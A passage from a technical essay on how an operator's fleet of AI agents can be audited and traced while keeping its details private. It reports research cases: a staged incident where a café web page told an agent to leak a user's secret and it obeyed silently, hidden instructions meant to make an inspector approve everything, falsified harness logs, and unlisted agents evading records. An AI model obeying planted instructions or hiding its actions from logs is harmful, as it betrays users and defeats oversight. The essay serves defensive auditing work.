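If nothing else changed, instance 412 could make payments and ran on model A. No single total shows this, and the broker never opened the entry. The reverse case is more useful to a thief, because if the number of payment agents rises from 59 to 60 just as a new agent introduces itself, the thief has found an active agent that can make payments.

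The change in any total is the number of instances with that feature that joined, minus the number that left. When only one instance joins or leaves, the changes reveal exactly which of the counted features it has, but when hundreds do, the changes reveal little about any one of them. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't prevent this inference and in fact strengthens it, because the haulier can be sure the totals are accurate.

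The broker could round its figures to the nearest ten. Both 60 and 59 would then be published as 60, which would hide the retirement of instance 412. But if the number fell from 55 to 54, the published figure would drop from 60 to 50, and the haulier would learn just as much as it would without rounding. This would happen less often with wider bands because they have fewer boundaries. For example, the broker could publish that between 50 and 99 instances can make payments, with a proof that the true number is in that band.

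An auditor can't use a rounded figure such as "about 1,000" to check whether a few instances are missing. The operator should therefore give the auditor exact figures in confidence and publish only rounded ones. If both sets of proofs use the same root, the auditor can confirm that the public figures describe the list it checked.

Reporting less often also helps hide individual instances, because more of them come and go between reports. A monthly figure would combine the retirement of instance 412 with hundreds of other changes. But an auditor who saw only monthly figures might wait weeks to learn that the number of payment agents had jumped from 60 to 600. Each figure should also cover every instance that ran during the month, not just those still running on the last day.

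The broker can reduce this drawback by committing to its record every minute but publishing totals only once a month. The roots fix the record without revealing any totals, and if the auditor has reason to ask about 14:00 on 9 July, the broker can prove the figure for that minute. The broker should include a dummy entry with a new salt in each commitment so that the root always changes, because an unchanged root would show that nothing had happened. It should also share these exact figures only with the auditor, since anyone with the totals for both 13:59 and 14:01 could make the same subtraction as the haulier.

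The timing of proofs can also reveal information. Gopalakrishna points out that a burst of limit checks shows that a firm is trading, even though each check hides the amount. If the broker's agents made a proof for every payment, anyone watching the traffic could count the payments. Sending proofs in batches or adding dummy ones would make the count less accurate, though he did not test either. Batching would also make a haulier wait for its answer, which may matter when a lorry is standing at the gate.

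## Who can uncover the withheld details, and under what conditions?

The freight broker can prove a fact about its fleet without revealing its list, but it chooses which facts to prove, and after a loss it may prefer to prove none. The customer then needs someone else who can uncover the hidden entry, and the broker wants assurance that this person will not uncover the other 999. Proposals for doing this differ mostly in who can refuse a request, who could misuse the power to uncover entries, and whether a victim can start the process.

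### Signing as an unnamed member

With a *group signature*, one member of a group signs a message, and anybody can check that some member signed it without learning which. An *opening authority* can later identify the signer. The idea dates from 1991. Suppose that the broker forms a group of its sixty payment agents. On the outline in *Nicknames for Group Signatures* (2025), the scheme works like this:

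1. To join, instance 412 makes a secret key and exchanges messages with an *issuer*, which certifies the instance as a member and adds it to a registration list.
2. When instance 412 makes a payment, it signs the payment notice with its key.
3. The customer checks the signature with one public key that serves the whole group, and learns only that a payment agent in the broker's fleet signed the notice.
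4. In a dispute, the opening authority uses its own secret key to find the signer, and produces a proof that it has named the right one.
5. Anybody, including a judge, can check that proof.

A signature can both hide and identify its signer because part of it is encrypted. *Foundations of Group Signatures*, by Bellare, Micciancio and Warinschi, describes a construction in which a member signs the message in the ordinary way, then encrypts the signature and its certificate for the opening authority. The member adds a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted part contains a valid signature from a certified member. The customer can check this proof, but only the authority can decrypt the encrypted part.

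That construction showed that such schemes are possible, but it was too slow to use. Camenisch (1998), in *A Group Signature Scheme Based on an RSA-Variant*, designed a scheme in which the lengths of the signature and the public key don't depend on the size of the group, so neither length would reveal how many payment agents the broker has. *Short Group Signatures* (Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, 2004) later reduced group signatures to about the size of an ordinary RSA signature, a widely used kind.

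Bellare and colleagues define anonymity as a guessing game. An attacker picks a message and two members, $i_0$ and $i_1$. One of the two signs the message, and the attacker guesses which. The attacker's advantage is

$$\mathrm{Adv} = \Pr[\text{guess } i_1 \mid i_1 \text{ signed}] - \Pr[\text{guess } i_1 \mid i_0 \text{ signed}],$$

and it must be practically zero, even if the attacker has every member's secret key and can get any other signature opened. A thief who copied the keys of all sixty payment agents still could not tell from last week's notices which agent had signed them.

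Their other requirement, traceability, covers both evasion and false blame. Members who conspire must not be able to produce a valid signature that, when opened, identifies nobody or identifies someone outside the conspiracy, even if they have stolen the opening key. Someone who stole only that key could identify signers but could not sign in their names.

In this model, one manager creates all the keys at the start, so the manager could still sign as any member, and nobody can join later. *Foundations of Group Signatures* (Bellare, Shi and Zhang, 2004) allows members to join over time, as instances do in a fleet. Each new member makes its own key and the opening authority has to prove its findings, so the authorities cannot blame an innocent member.

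This last guarantee is weaker for a fleet of agents than for a group of people because it depends on members keeping their keys to themselves, and the broker runs the computers that store all sixty keys. An engineer could let an unapproved agent sign with instance 412's key, and the opening authority would then name 412. Some systems share keys by design. In the Chinese identity system that He and colleagues describe, subagents that use their parent's connector also use its key, so a signature identifies only the cluster of parent and subagents.

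### Three trustees out of five

The broker would not want one person to be able to unmask all its payment agents. It could divide the opening key among five trustees, such as an insurer, a bank, an audit firm, a trade association and a retired judge, so that at least three of them must cooperate to identify a signer.

The usual method hides the key $s$ in a curve, $f(x) = s + ax + bx^2$, and gives trustee $i$ the value $f(i)$. All the arithmetic is done with remainders after division by a large prime. With the toy prime 97 and $f(x) = 42 + 7x + 3x^2$, the five shares are 52, 68, 90, 21 and 55. The first three trustees can recover the key, because for any such curve

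$$s = 3f(1) - 3f(2) + f(3) = 156 - 204 + 90 = 42.$$

Two trustees learn nothing, since for every possible key there is exactly one curve that fits their two shares.

Suppose that the customer who lost £8,000 to a false invoice wants to sue the broker for negligence. The signed payment notice proves that the broker's fleet made the payment, but not which agent did or what its instructions were. The customer takes the notice and a bank statement to the trustees, and three of them agree to act. In many schemes, decrypting the signature means raising a number $c$ inside it to the power $s$. Each trustee can do this with a share alone, and anybody can combine the results:

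$$c^{s} = \big(c^{f(1)}\big)^{3}\,\big(c^{f(2)}\big)^{-3}\,c^{f(3)}.$$

The trustees open the signature and find that instance 412 made it. They never put the key together, so this doesn't let them open the other signatures. The broker must then produce entry 412 from the list it committed to before the dispute. That entry is only the broker's own description of the instance, like the state's own declaration that an inspector under an arms treaty starts from.

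Requiring more trustees to agree makes abuse less likely but deadlock more likely. Suppose three of the five trustees must agree. If each independently has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three are corrupt is about 0.9 per cent. If each independently has a 10 per cent chance of refusing or disappearing, the chance of deadlock is also about 0.9 per cent. With a single trustee, both figures would be 10 per cent. If all five had to agree, abuse would be almost impossible, but the chance of deadlock would be 41 per cent. These figures assume that the trustees are independent, so they mean little if the broker appoints five friends. He et al. raise the same doubt about a national scheme, where the state would probably choose all the trustees.

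Cryptographers have also designed a variant in which the trustees need a separate token to open each message, and a different authority must issue it. A court could issue a token for the disputed notice, and the trustees would still be unable to see the details of any other payment.

### Blocking one bad agent

The anonymity that protects the payment agents also protects an agent that misbehaves. Suppose a freight exchange, a website where brokers advertise loads, receives complaints about forty false advertisements, each signed by a member of the broker's fleet. The advertisements may all have come from one instance, or from as many as forty. The exchange can block the whole group, including many honest agents, or ask the trustees to open all forty signatures.

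Linkable group signatures show when two messages have the same signer, so the exchange could block an agent without learning which one it was. But *Sponsored Group Signature and its Application to Privacy-preserving Guest Access* (2026) points out that opening one linked signature effectively reveals who made all the others. Opening a signature to settle the customer's £8,000 dispute would therefore expose every job that instance 412 had ever signed for. Ring signatures, a related technique, avoid this by having no opening authority, but then nobody could identify the agent for the customer.

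A partial answer is to give each instance a separate, fixed pseudonym for each counterparty. Instance 412 could calculate its pseudonym for the exchange as $H(k\,\|\,\text{exchange})$, where $k$ is the instance's secret and $H$ is a hash function. The exchange would see the same pseudonym on every advertisement and could block it. A haulier would see a different pseudonym, and the haulier and the exchange could not link the two. If the trustees opened the pseudonym used at the exchange, they would expose only what 412 had done there.

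A regular counterparty could still estimate the size of the group from how often pseudonyms repeated. If each job went to one of the sixty payment agents at random, a haulier with 100 jobs would expect to see about 49 different pseudonyms. The broker could also escape a block by replacing the blocked instance with one that has a new secret. To prevent this, somebody outside the fleet has to know which pseudonyms share a configuration or owner.

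### Leaving the record with somebody else

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose in AI Frontiers, an online magazine, giving this role to a registry. The plan came from an August 2026 workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies. Each agent would register through a third party and receive what they call a *pairwise pseudonymous identifier*. They compare it to a licence plate, which means little by itself but lets others trace the owner through the registry. They want the system to follow agents that split, merge or copy themselves, and to work whether an agent exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

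The registry would also hold a profile of each agent, normally including the agent's models, the tests they have undergone, the agent's provider, the person or firm it acts for, and what it is allowed to do. A counterparty could ignore all this, confirm only that the identifier exists, or ask about particular items. A haulier might accept a £300 job without asking anything, but check the agent's authority before taking a £50,000 one. Sensitive items would go to a *data escrow*, a neutral third party that keeps them secret and releases some or all of them under due process of law if the agent has caused harm.

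This greatly benefits the broker's customer because the record is already outside the broker's control when the dispute begins. But a store of many firms' fleet lists is an attractive target, and Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge the danger of centralised registries. They don't specify what a customer would have to show to have the record released. If customers had to prove that a particular instance caused the harm, they might need the escrowed record to do so. It would be fairer to require a signed payment notice and evidence of the loss.

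Dividing the record between two holders would reduce the danger of a breach, because a thief or corrupt official at either one could not link an agent to a named person from that holder's records alone. In the system that He and colleagues describe, the Ministry of Public Security holds the name behind each reference number but has no record of the person's agents. The State Information Center, a government body, registers the agents under these numbers, without names. To trace an agent, a legal authority first obtains the number from the Center and then the name from the Ministry.

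The broker could adapt this to its list. One escrow would record that a certain pseudonym belongs to entry 412, and the other would hold the model, permissions and instructions of each numbered entry. The second escrow would have to hold the entries without the broker's name, or its staff could learn most of what a rival wants to know.

He and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their design. Both bodies belong to one state, and nothing technical prevents disclosure if the state orders it from both. Neither body's log contains a complete trace, so no inspector can review one from end to end, and the person traced receives no notice. They concede that a scheme with several key-holders, like the five trustees, would resist abuse better, but it would need a way to manage, replace and recover the keys, and tracing would stop if too few holders were available. They advise against using escrow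 at all where courts can't restrain the tracing authority.

They also think a country with reliable courts should refuse a tracing request from a country without them unless the request meets the first country's standards. A haulier abroad might therefore win an order from its local court but still be unable to get the details from the escrow in the broker's country.

### An AI inspector in protected hardware

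Trustees and escrows either reveal an entry or keep it closed. An inspector who read the whole record but answered only "true" or "false" would reveal less. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) gives this job to a language-model agent running in an enclave, the protected part of a processor described earlier. The organisation under inspection hashes all its files before the audit starts, so it can't change them in response to a question. An outside party sends questions, and the agent searches the files and answers "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", with no explanation.

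Each answer can convey at most two bits of information, because there are four possibilities. Rowstron suggests a limit of about 40 questions, which gives

$$40 \times \log_2 4 = 80 \text{ bits}$$

per session. This protects long secrets much better than short ones. Identifying which 60 of the broker's 1,000 instances can make payments takes about 323 bits, so one session could not reveal the full set. But 16 questions would again be enough to find one instance's payment limit, so a session could expose two of them, and a thief may need only one. The operator should therefore restrict the subjects of the questions as well as their number, and count questions across sessions.

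Rowstron tested the system on the published code for 21 computer science papers, treating the code as secret. The first two questions were whether the code implemented the paper and whether it had produced the paper's results. With the right paper, 37 of the 42 answers were the expected "yes", and the other five seemed correct when Rowstron checked them. With a paper chosen at random from the others, all 42 answers were "no". This is encouraging, though a random paper is an easy mismatch to detect. A harder case arose by accident when a draft of Rowstron's own paper described limits on questions that had not yet been added to the code, and the inspector noticed the discrepancy.

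The other three questions were only about the code, for example whether its quality was good enough for production. Changing the paper should have made no difference to these answers, but 18 of them changed. Rowstron describes this as less than 20 per cent, which is true of all 105 answers, but 18 is 29 per cent of the 63 answers to those three questions. An auditor of the broker's fleet should probably ask whether the payment agents' instructions require a check on new recipients, rather than whether the instructions are adequate.

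These tests were also not fully private, because the inspector sent what it read to Gemini, Google's model, and the test computer only imitated an enclave. If the broker's inspector ran on model A, the maker of model A could learn how much business the broker gave to the makers of B and C. A small model inside the enclave would avoid this but reason less well. Rowstron expects providers will soon run their large models in protected hardware, which would ease this trade-off between privacy and reasoning ability.

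A dishonest operator could also hide instructions in its files that tell the inspector to approve everything. Rowstron accepts that the system can't reliably prevent this. The system relies instead on a signed record of every file the inspector read, so that a court could find the hidden instructions later. But the operator holds the readable copy, and somebody must suspect hidden instructions before asking a court to order the operator to release it.

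Protected hardware could also help with the copied keys. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for cases where the machine's owner is the suspected party. The system produces evidence, from an enclave or from records of the agent's encrypted connections, that an output came from a declared configuration of model, tools and instructions. An unapproved agent could not then pass off its work as instance 412's. The owner can still suppress outputs, so the evidence shows that the outputs an outsider receives are genuine, but not that they are complete.

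Combining such evidence for a whole fleet is harder. In their survey *When Agents Handle Secrets*, Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) find no widely established system that protects agents end to end. An enclave around one instance does not cover the tools it uses or the other instances that send it work.

### Recording every disclosure

Anyone with the power to uncover the withheld details may misuse it, and the broker might never find out. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem for people who give private information to an AI agent in protected hardware. Its system, CORDE, releases the information only after recording exactly what it is about to send, to whom and why. The user can read these records in a log kept in a separate protected environment.

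The log assigns consecutive numbers to each user's records and signs the latest number. A user who receives records 1 to 57, with a signed statement that 57 is the latest, knows that none is missing. In a test of 723 tasks, the log's records matched all 13,402 requests that the agent sent to outside services. Tasks took an average of 154.3 seconds, compared with 153.7 without the records.

Shiina and colleagues also staged an incident in which a user told an agent a secret and later asked it for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained an instruction to send the secret to another address, and the agent obeyed without telling the user. The user found the secret in the log and complained. A second agent then read the conversation inside the protected environment and told the provider what had caused the leak without repeating the secret. This was a single demonstration with invented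 data, but it shows how a victim could start an investigation that reveals only its result.

The log doesn't prevent an improper disclosure, and it helps only if somebody reads it. The provider could record a message that only the provider can decrypt, so the user would have proof that something was sent but wouldn't know what. A serious crash could also make the records inaccessible, though the user would then get an error rather than an incomplete list that looks complete.

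This method would suit opening authorities, though nobody seems to have applied it to them. Before revealing entry 412, the trustees or the escrow would have to record, where the broker could read it, what they were revealing, to whom and why. That would supply the notice and the complete trace that He and colleagues say their design lacks. A court might need to delay the broker's access to the record for a few weeks if the broker might destroy evidence.

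### Can the victim start the process?

| Arrangement | Who can refuse? | Who could abuse it? | Can the victim start it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group signature with three of five trustees | Any three trustees | Any three trustees acting together | Yes, if the rules let customers apply |
| Pseudonym for each counterparty | The registry, if asked for the owner | The registry, which can link the pseudonyms | The victim can block the agent at once, but needs the registry to identify it |
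| Data escrow | The escrow, until the law compels it | The escrow's staff, or a thief who breaks in | Yes, through legal process |
| China's two agencies | Either agency, without a valid legal order | A state that compels both | Only by persuading the authorities to trace the agent |
| AI inspector in an enclave | The operator | The questioner, within the limit, or an outside model provider | Only if the operator accepts the victim as questioner |
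| Log of disclosures | The provider can withhold the log, but the user will notice | A provider that invents reasons for disclosure | Yes, if the victim is the user whose data left |

The AI inspector gives the victim the least power. The operator decides whether to accept a questioner, sets the number of questions and has to countersign each answer. A broker facing a lawsuit could refuse the inspection, though a court or an insurer might hold the refusal against it. Inspection therefore suits a regulator or a large customer that can insist on it in advance. With the log, the limitation is that the broker would be the user of the AI service, so its defrauded customer would be an outsider with no right to read the records.

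Arbel and colleagues would let investigators trace an A-corp's token back to a human principal, but this too helps a victim only once somebody agrees to investigate. The broker could remove much of this difficulty by writing contracts that entitle any customer with a signed payment notice and evidence of a loss to apply to the trustees, and that require an answer within, say, fourteen days. The customer would then not have to persuade the police to investigate an £8,000 loss.

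A rival could exploit such a right by booking a shipment, claiming a loss and asking for the entry for the instance involved. An application fee would deter some false claimants but also some genuine victims. The trustees could instead pass the entry to an independent expert, who would tell the customer only whether the instance had exceeded its permissions or skipped a required check. The customer could use that answer to decide whether to sue, and a rival would learn almost nothing about how the broker runs its fleet.

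## How can an auditor know that no agents were left off the list?

The trustees can identify instance 412 because the freight broker listed it and gave it a key, so they cannot identify an agent that nobody listed. To rule out such agents, an auditor needs an *independent record* of the fleet's actions, one that neither the agents nor the team running them can alter. Better cryptography on the broker's own list cannot replace this record, as a short proof shows.

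### Why a signed list can't prove itself complete

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the proof for claims such as "a person approved every email the agent sent in March". An auditor can find a claim supported, contradicted or undecidable. The audited party, which is the agent and the team that runs it, writes and signs its own records and may leave actions out. Independent writers, such as a mail gateway that other staff run, accurately record whatever passes through them. A *world* is one possible history of the period, including all the records. A decision rule is *sound* if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

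Lemma 1 concerns two worlds in which the auditor has the same records, but the claim is true in one and false in the other. A rule based only on those records must give the same verdict in both. A verdict of "true" or "false" would be wrong in one of them, so a sound rule must return "undecidable".

Corollary 1 applies the lemma to omissions. If a forbidden action could always take place without changing the independent records, then "supported" is never a sound verdict on the claim that no such action took place. If the claim is false, the verdict is wrong. If the claim is true, the auditor would still have seen the same evidence had a forbidden action taken place and the audited party left it out of its log. Corollary 3 adds that signatures and hash chains don't help, even if an outsider holds a checkpoint of them, because the omitted action changes none of them.

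Zhao's proofs are about actions, not about who belongs to a fleet, but the argument carries over. Take the claim that every instance that ran in July is on the broker's list. In world 1, only the 1,000 listed instances ran. In world 2, an unlisted payment agent ran as well and left no trace in any independent record. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be everything the auditor receives in each world: the list, the signatures, the published root and any zero-knowledge proofs. The broker makes all of these from the list, so they can be identical, and for any rule $f$

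$$R_1 = R_2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f(R_1)=f(R_2).$$

The claim is true in world 1 and false in world 2, so the only sound verdict is "undecidable". A proof that all 60 listed payment agents run an approved version wouldn't change that verdict, because it would pass in both worlds.

Disproving that the list is complete takes much less evidence than proving it, because one missing agent that demonstrably belonged to the fleet is enough. But it can be hard to show whose agent it was. In one of Zhao's invented cases, an agent's log is signed, passes every check and records three emails, while the mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The auditor can't reach a verdict on that email until another record shows who sent it.

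*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out an earlier framework by some of the same researchers, which treats the protection of a record and its coverage as separate requirements. Under its five requirements, an auditor must be able to establish what the agent did, in what context, whether that complied with a stated policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. The framework has four grades of protection, which are no protection, logs that allow only additions, logs with a hash chain, and signed logs. Because these grades don't measure coverage, the broker's list could reach the top grade and still omit fifty agents.

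Nian and colleagues consider it an open problem to distinguish events that did not happen from events that nobody recorded. They suggest marking the start and end of each phase of an agent's work. In a fleet, these markers would let an auditor notice an instance that has a start marker but no end marker, though not an instance that has neither.

### What an outside record caught

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a harness falsify its own record. They added a hash chain to the programming agent aider, so that each entry in the record included a hash of the one before. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, because it would only have exposed a later change to the record, and the record was false from the start.

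The researchers also kept a ledger outside the harness that logged every request to the model, every reply, every process the agent started and every file it changed. Software then compared the ledger with the record, counting anything found only in the ledger as an omission and anything found only in the record as an invention. The comparison found all 28 falsehoods.

Later tests were closer to a real audit, in which the auditor sees one unfamiliar record at a time:

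| Test | Alterations found | False alarms on unaltered records |
|---|---|---|
| Records from runs with a second company's model | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 under the exceptions chosen in advance |
| Records from runs with a third company's model, all rules fixed first | 64 of 66 | None of 84 in the check for inventions |

The second row is better evidence, because the researchers wrote some exceptions for the first test after reading the records. In the second test, the check for omissions also correctly flagged 15 of the 84 unaltered records. SWE-agent, another programming agent, rejects any reply that contains several tool calls and records neither the reply nor the rejection. These omissions were unintentional, and the records looked complete.

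Reading the harness's record carefully is a poor substitute for comparing it with a second account. One AI examiner noticed 49 per cent of the altered copies of the record and wrongly suspected 5 per cent of the unaltered ones. Another noticed 85 per cent but wrongly suspected 42 per cent of the unaltered ones. A panel of people noticed 37 per cent of the altered copies. None of the sixteen agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

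The method assumes that the harness can reach the model only through the logging proxy and that the operator is honest. In the second test, the researchers enforced the first assumption by blocking every other network route. The assumption of honesty is a bigger problem for an auditor, since the operator may be the suspect. As a safeguard, the researchers retrieved the model provider's own copies of all 708 calls in that test, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. But they looked up the calls by their identification numbers, so the matches show only that the calls in the ledger are genuine. To learn whether any calls were missing from the ledger, an auditor would need the provider's full list of calls for the account.

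None of these tests involved an unlisted agent. In a fleet, an unlisted agent would probably show up if it used the same proxy as the others, because the ledger would contain calls that no listed instance could account for. If it used another route to a model, the ledger would contain none of those calls.

### Checking the list, or checking against it

Suppose that 20 of the broker's 1,000 listed instances break a rule, perhaps by paying new recipients without a check. An auditor picks 100 entries at random and examines those instances thoroughly. The chance of missing all 20 is

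$$\binom{980}{100}\Big/\binom{1000}{100} \approx 0.12.$$

That is about 12 per cent, and examining 138 entries instead of 100 would bring it just below 5 per cent. The auditor can be as certain about the listed instances as the budget allows.

Now suppose that another 50 instances ran but are not on the list. An auditor who samples the list will miss all 50, even if the sample includes all 1,000 entries.

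The odds change if the auditor starts from an independent record and looks for each instance on the list. As Zhao points out, financial auditors test completeness in this direction, by tracing from outside sources into a company's books. If a gateway recorded all 1,050 instances and the auditor drew 100 of those, the chance of missing all 50 unlisted ones would be

$$\binom{1000}{100}\Big/\binom{1050}{100} \approx 0.006,$$

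or 0.6 per cent. With both records in digital form, a computer could compare every entry and the auditor would need no sample. The result is only as good as the gateway's coverage, however. If just ten of the fifty had passed through it, a sample of 100 would miss all ten about 35 per cent of the time, and even a full comparison would not reveal the other forty.

### Which independent records could an auditor use?

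An agent can avoid the broker's list, but it can't do much without calling a model or using a tool. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording what multi-agent systems do, has five observation points: calls to a model, calls to a tool, messages between agents, changes to memory, and delegation of work. Software that the agents can't influence assigns consecutive numbers to the entries at each point. If entries 56 and 58 are present but 57 is not, the auditor knows that an entry is missing. The numbering reveals gaps only on channels that somebody monitors.

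An auditor can check the log of the broker's *authorisation server*, the system that grants permissions. If the bank accepts payment instructions only with a grant from that server, the log lists every credential that could have moved money. It misses agents that borrow a colleague's credential or a person's login, and agents whose work needs no permission. It also shows which instances can pay and how much, the information most useful to a thief. Under Zhao's model, another team in the same firm can run the server. That is enough if the auditor suspects the agents or their engineers, but if the auditor suspects the broker itself, someone outside the firm has to run the server or hold a copy of its log.

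A *gateway* is a checkpoint that actions must pass through, and its log shows what the agents did as well as what they were allowed to do. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a recorder of this kind and states that it does not record actions that bypass the gateway. The recorder groups events into batches and links each batch to the previous one, so an auditor can detect a missing batch but not an event missing from within a batch. The paper calls this a fundamental boundary of audits that rely on software. Running the gateway in protected hardware would make it harder to avoid, though the paper leaves this to future work. A gateway log would also reveal how many jobs the broker books, when, and with whom.

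Model providers keep usage records that the broker can't change. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes how the evidence about an agent is normally split. The affected service sees the agent's actions but not the account behind them, while the provider has logs linked to an account but no quick way to find the right session among thousands. Combining the two was slow in the Hugging Face case. An auditor could ask for both sets of records in advance.

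Suppose that the provider of model B reports 812,400 requests from the broker in July, and the logs of the 250 listed instances account for 811,900. An unlisted agent might have made the other 500, or the logs might have left out failed requests. Either way, the broker has to explain the difference. The provider needs to give the auditor only one total, which reveals very little. The provider's records don't include agents that run on another company's model, on an employee's personal account, or on an open model installed on the broker's own machines. An auditor who collected totals from every provider would also learn how the broker divides its business among them.

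*Counterparties* could keep records too. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes the Sello protocol, in which the service that an agent calls writes and signs a receipt of what it observed. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a public log. Neither the agent nor the company that hosts it can forge a receipt.

Figuera assumes an owner who distrusts the company that hosts the agent. Here the broker is both owner and operator, so an auditor would need the broker's decryption key, or the services would have to encrypt a copy for the auditor. A receipt for an unlisted agent's credential might also go unnoticed in the log, because the owner finds receipts by searching for the credentials it gave its agents. Each receipt's contents are secret, but its header is readable and contains a hash of the agent's credential and an identifier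 for the service's key. A rival could apparently use the headers to count how often each of the broker's credentials was used and see which services it was used with.

Figuera acknowledges that an agent that calls no participating service leaves no receipts, and that services can collude with the operator. Proving that each receipt is genuine doesn't prove that the set is complete. Services also currently have no reason to issue receipts.

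Hauliers and banks have more reason to refuse unlisted agents. A bank could require every payment agent to prove that it is on the list whose root the broker has published, and reject any that can't. An unlisted agent could still exist, but it couldn't pay anyone through that bank. The auditor would then only have to confirm that the bank refuses agents without a proof, instead of finding every hidden agent. This protects only what the bank controls, so an unlisted agent could still write misleading quotes or copy customers' files.

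| Record | Unlisted agents it would miss | What it reveals about the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation server | Those that borrow a credential or need no permission | Which instances may do what, including the payment agents |
| Gateway | Those that take another route | The timing, volume and recipients of the fleet's actions |
| Model provider's usage records | Those on another provider, a personal account or the firm's own machines | Use of that model, and the split by model if all providers report |
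| Counterparties' receipts or refusals | Those that deal only with services that don't take part | Which agents deal with whom, if counterparties compare notes |

An auditor also has to decide what a complete record would contain. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) defines coverage as the share of expected events that somebody observed, $M/N_{\text{expected}}$, and requires an independent rule for what to expect. The bank statement could provide one for the broker. If it shows 4,000 payments in July, the auditor can expect to match each one to a listed instance or a named employee. If only 3,996 match, coverage is 99.9 per cent, but the auditor should still investigate the other four. According to the paper, the ratio doesn't prove completeness. Even full coverage would not rule out an unlisted agent that made no payments.

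### One credential, many copies

All of these records identify agents by their credentials, which are easy to copy. Otsuka and colleagues explain that somebody can duplicate an API key (a secret string that identifies an account to a service) indefinitely, with no way to tell the copies apart. If seventeen copies of instance 412 use its key, the bank's and the gateway's records show one busy agent. The number of credentials in use is therefore only a minimum for the number of instances, which could be far higher.

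An unlisted agent that borrowed agent 412's key could pass even the bank's check, because it could also present the proof that 412 is on the list. The auditor would then find a matching entry for every payment.

Organisations often let agents share credentials, mostly for convenience. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which 45.6 per cent of organisations ran agents on shared API keys and only 21.9 per cent gave agents their own identities. Agents may also share credentials with people. In a survey reported in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human Actions* (2026), 68 per cent of organisations could not clearly tell agents' actions from people's. The alliance is an industry body, and the company Aembit commissioned the survey.

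One remedy is to issue each running process its own short-lived credential. Otsuka and colleagues describe SPIRE, software that checks details of a process before issuing it a credential, including which program image it came from and which account it runs under. That stops a rogue process from getting 412's credential just by asking for it. But the broker decides which processes to register, and subagents within one process would presumably still share a credential.

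Otsuka and colleagues say that nobody can ensure that an instance is unique without tying it to hardware. A key locked inside a chip can't leave the machine, so seventeen machines would need seventeen keys. That would not stop seventeen instances on one machine from taking turns with the same key. An auditor can look for signs of this, such as one credential being used for two long jobs at once or for work done faster than a single instance could manage, but a patient operator could avoid both.

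The broker and the auditor also need to agree beforehand whether they are counting models, configurations or instances. Zhao would call a claim auditable only if it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that will settle it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. "Our list is complete" specifies none of these, so a claim such as "Every process that called a model on our accounts between 1 and 31 July has an entry, and the providers' usage records will settle any dispute" comes much closer to being auditable.

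### Agents that the operator has forgotten

An operator may leave agents off its list because it doesn't know they exist. The Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) reports a survey of 418 IT and security staff in January 2026. Of these, 68 per cent were highly confident they could see their organisation's agents, yet 82 per cent had discovered unknown ones in the past year, and 41 per cent said this had happened several times. Respondents most often found the unknown agents among internal scripts and automation, followed by custom tools on language-model platforms.

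The survey deserves some caution because Token Security, which sells software for finding unknown agents, paid for it and helped to write the questionnaire. The headline also overstates the answers. The alliance's own article, *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026), says that 82 per cent had found at least one agent *or workflow* that their security or IT staff had not known about. That includes any firm that found a single forgotten workflow and listed it the same day. The figure is decent evidence that inventories are often incomplete at some point in a year, but it doesn't measure how many agents are missing from them today.

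Only 21 per cent of respondents had a formal process for retiring agents. Without one, an old agent may keep its credentials after it is removed from the list. For example, the broker's engineers might delete a payment agent from the inventory when a project ends but forget to stop it.

Forgotten agents can be hard to find because some ordinary programs behave just like them. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built a detector for Windows computers and tested it on 12 artificial agents and 9 ordinary programs, five times each, on one workstation. Rules that looked only at behaviour, such as whether a program talks to a remote service and also runs commands, raised a false alarm on every "behavioural twin", an ordinary program that behaves exactly like an agent but talks to something other than an AI model. The detector, which also checks which service a program connects to,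 flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most of its runs.

Scanning's main weakness is timing. A single scan found an intermittently active agent only about a third of the time. If eight hourly scans were independent, the chance that all of them would miss it is $(2/3)^8$, or about 4 per cent. But a subagent that runs for twenty seconds has only a 1 in 180 chance of being active when an hourly scan takes place. Canale and Soulis accept that the detector misses such agents, along with agents that reach a model through an undeclared relay. They also exclude cloud agents, which leave no footprint on a laptop, though much of a fleet like the broker's would probably run in the cloud. They say the test was too small to rank detectors, but it suggests that scanning is better suited to finding forgotten long-running agents than to checking a list of every instance that ran.

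### Declaring secret sites in stages

Arms-control researchers have worked on a version of this problem in which the list is a possible target for bombing. In the 2018 talks between the United States and North Korea, the United States wanted a full declaration of nuclear sites. North Korea had reason to fear that such a declaration would show an attacker where to strike if the talks failed. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, propose that North Korea commit to the full declaration at the start and reveal it in stages:

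1. Lay a grid over the map of the country, with points one minute of latitude or longitude apart, roughly a mile. That gives $7 \times 6 \times 60^2 = 151{,}200$ points.
2. Give each point a fixed leaf in a Merkle tree. The leaf holds a commitment to the details of the site there, or to the fact that there is none. A random number from the other side goes into each commitment to show that it is new.
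3. Publish only the root. The researchers expected about 100 to 200 sites, and the root reveals neither their number nor their positions.
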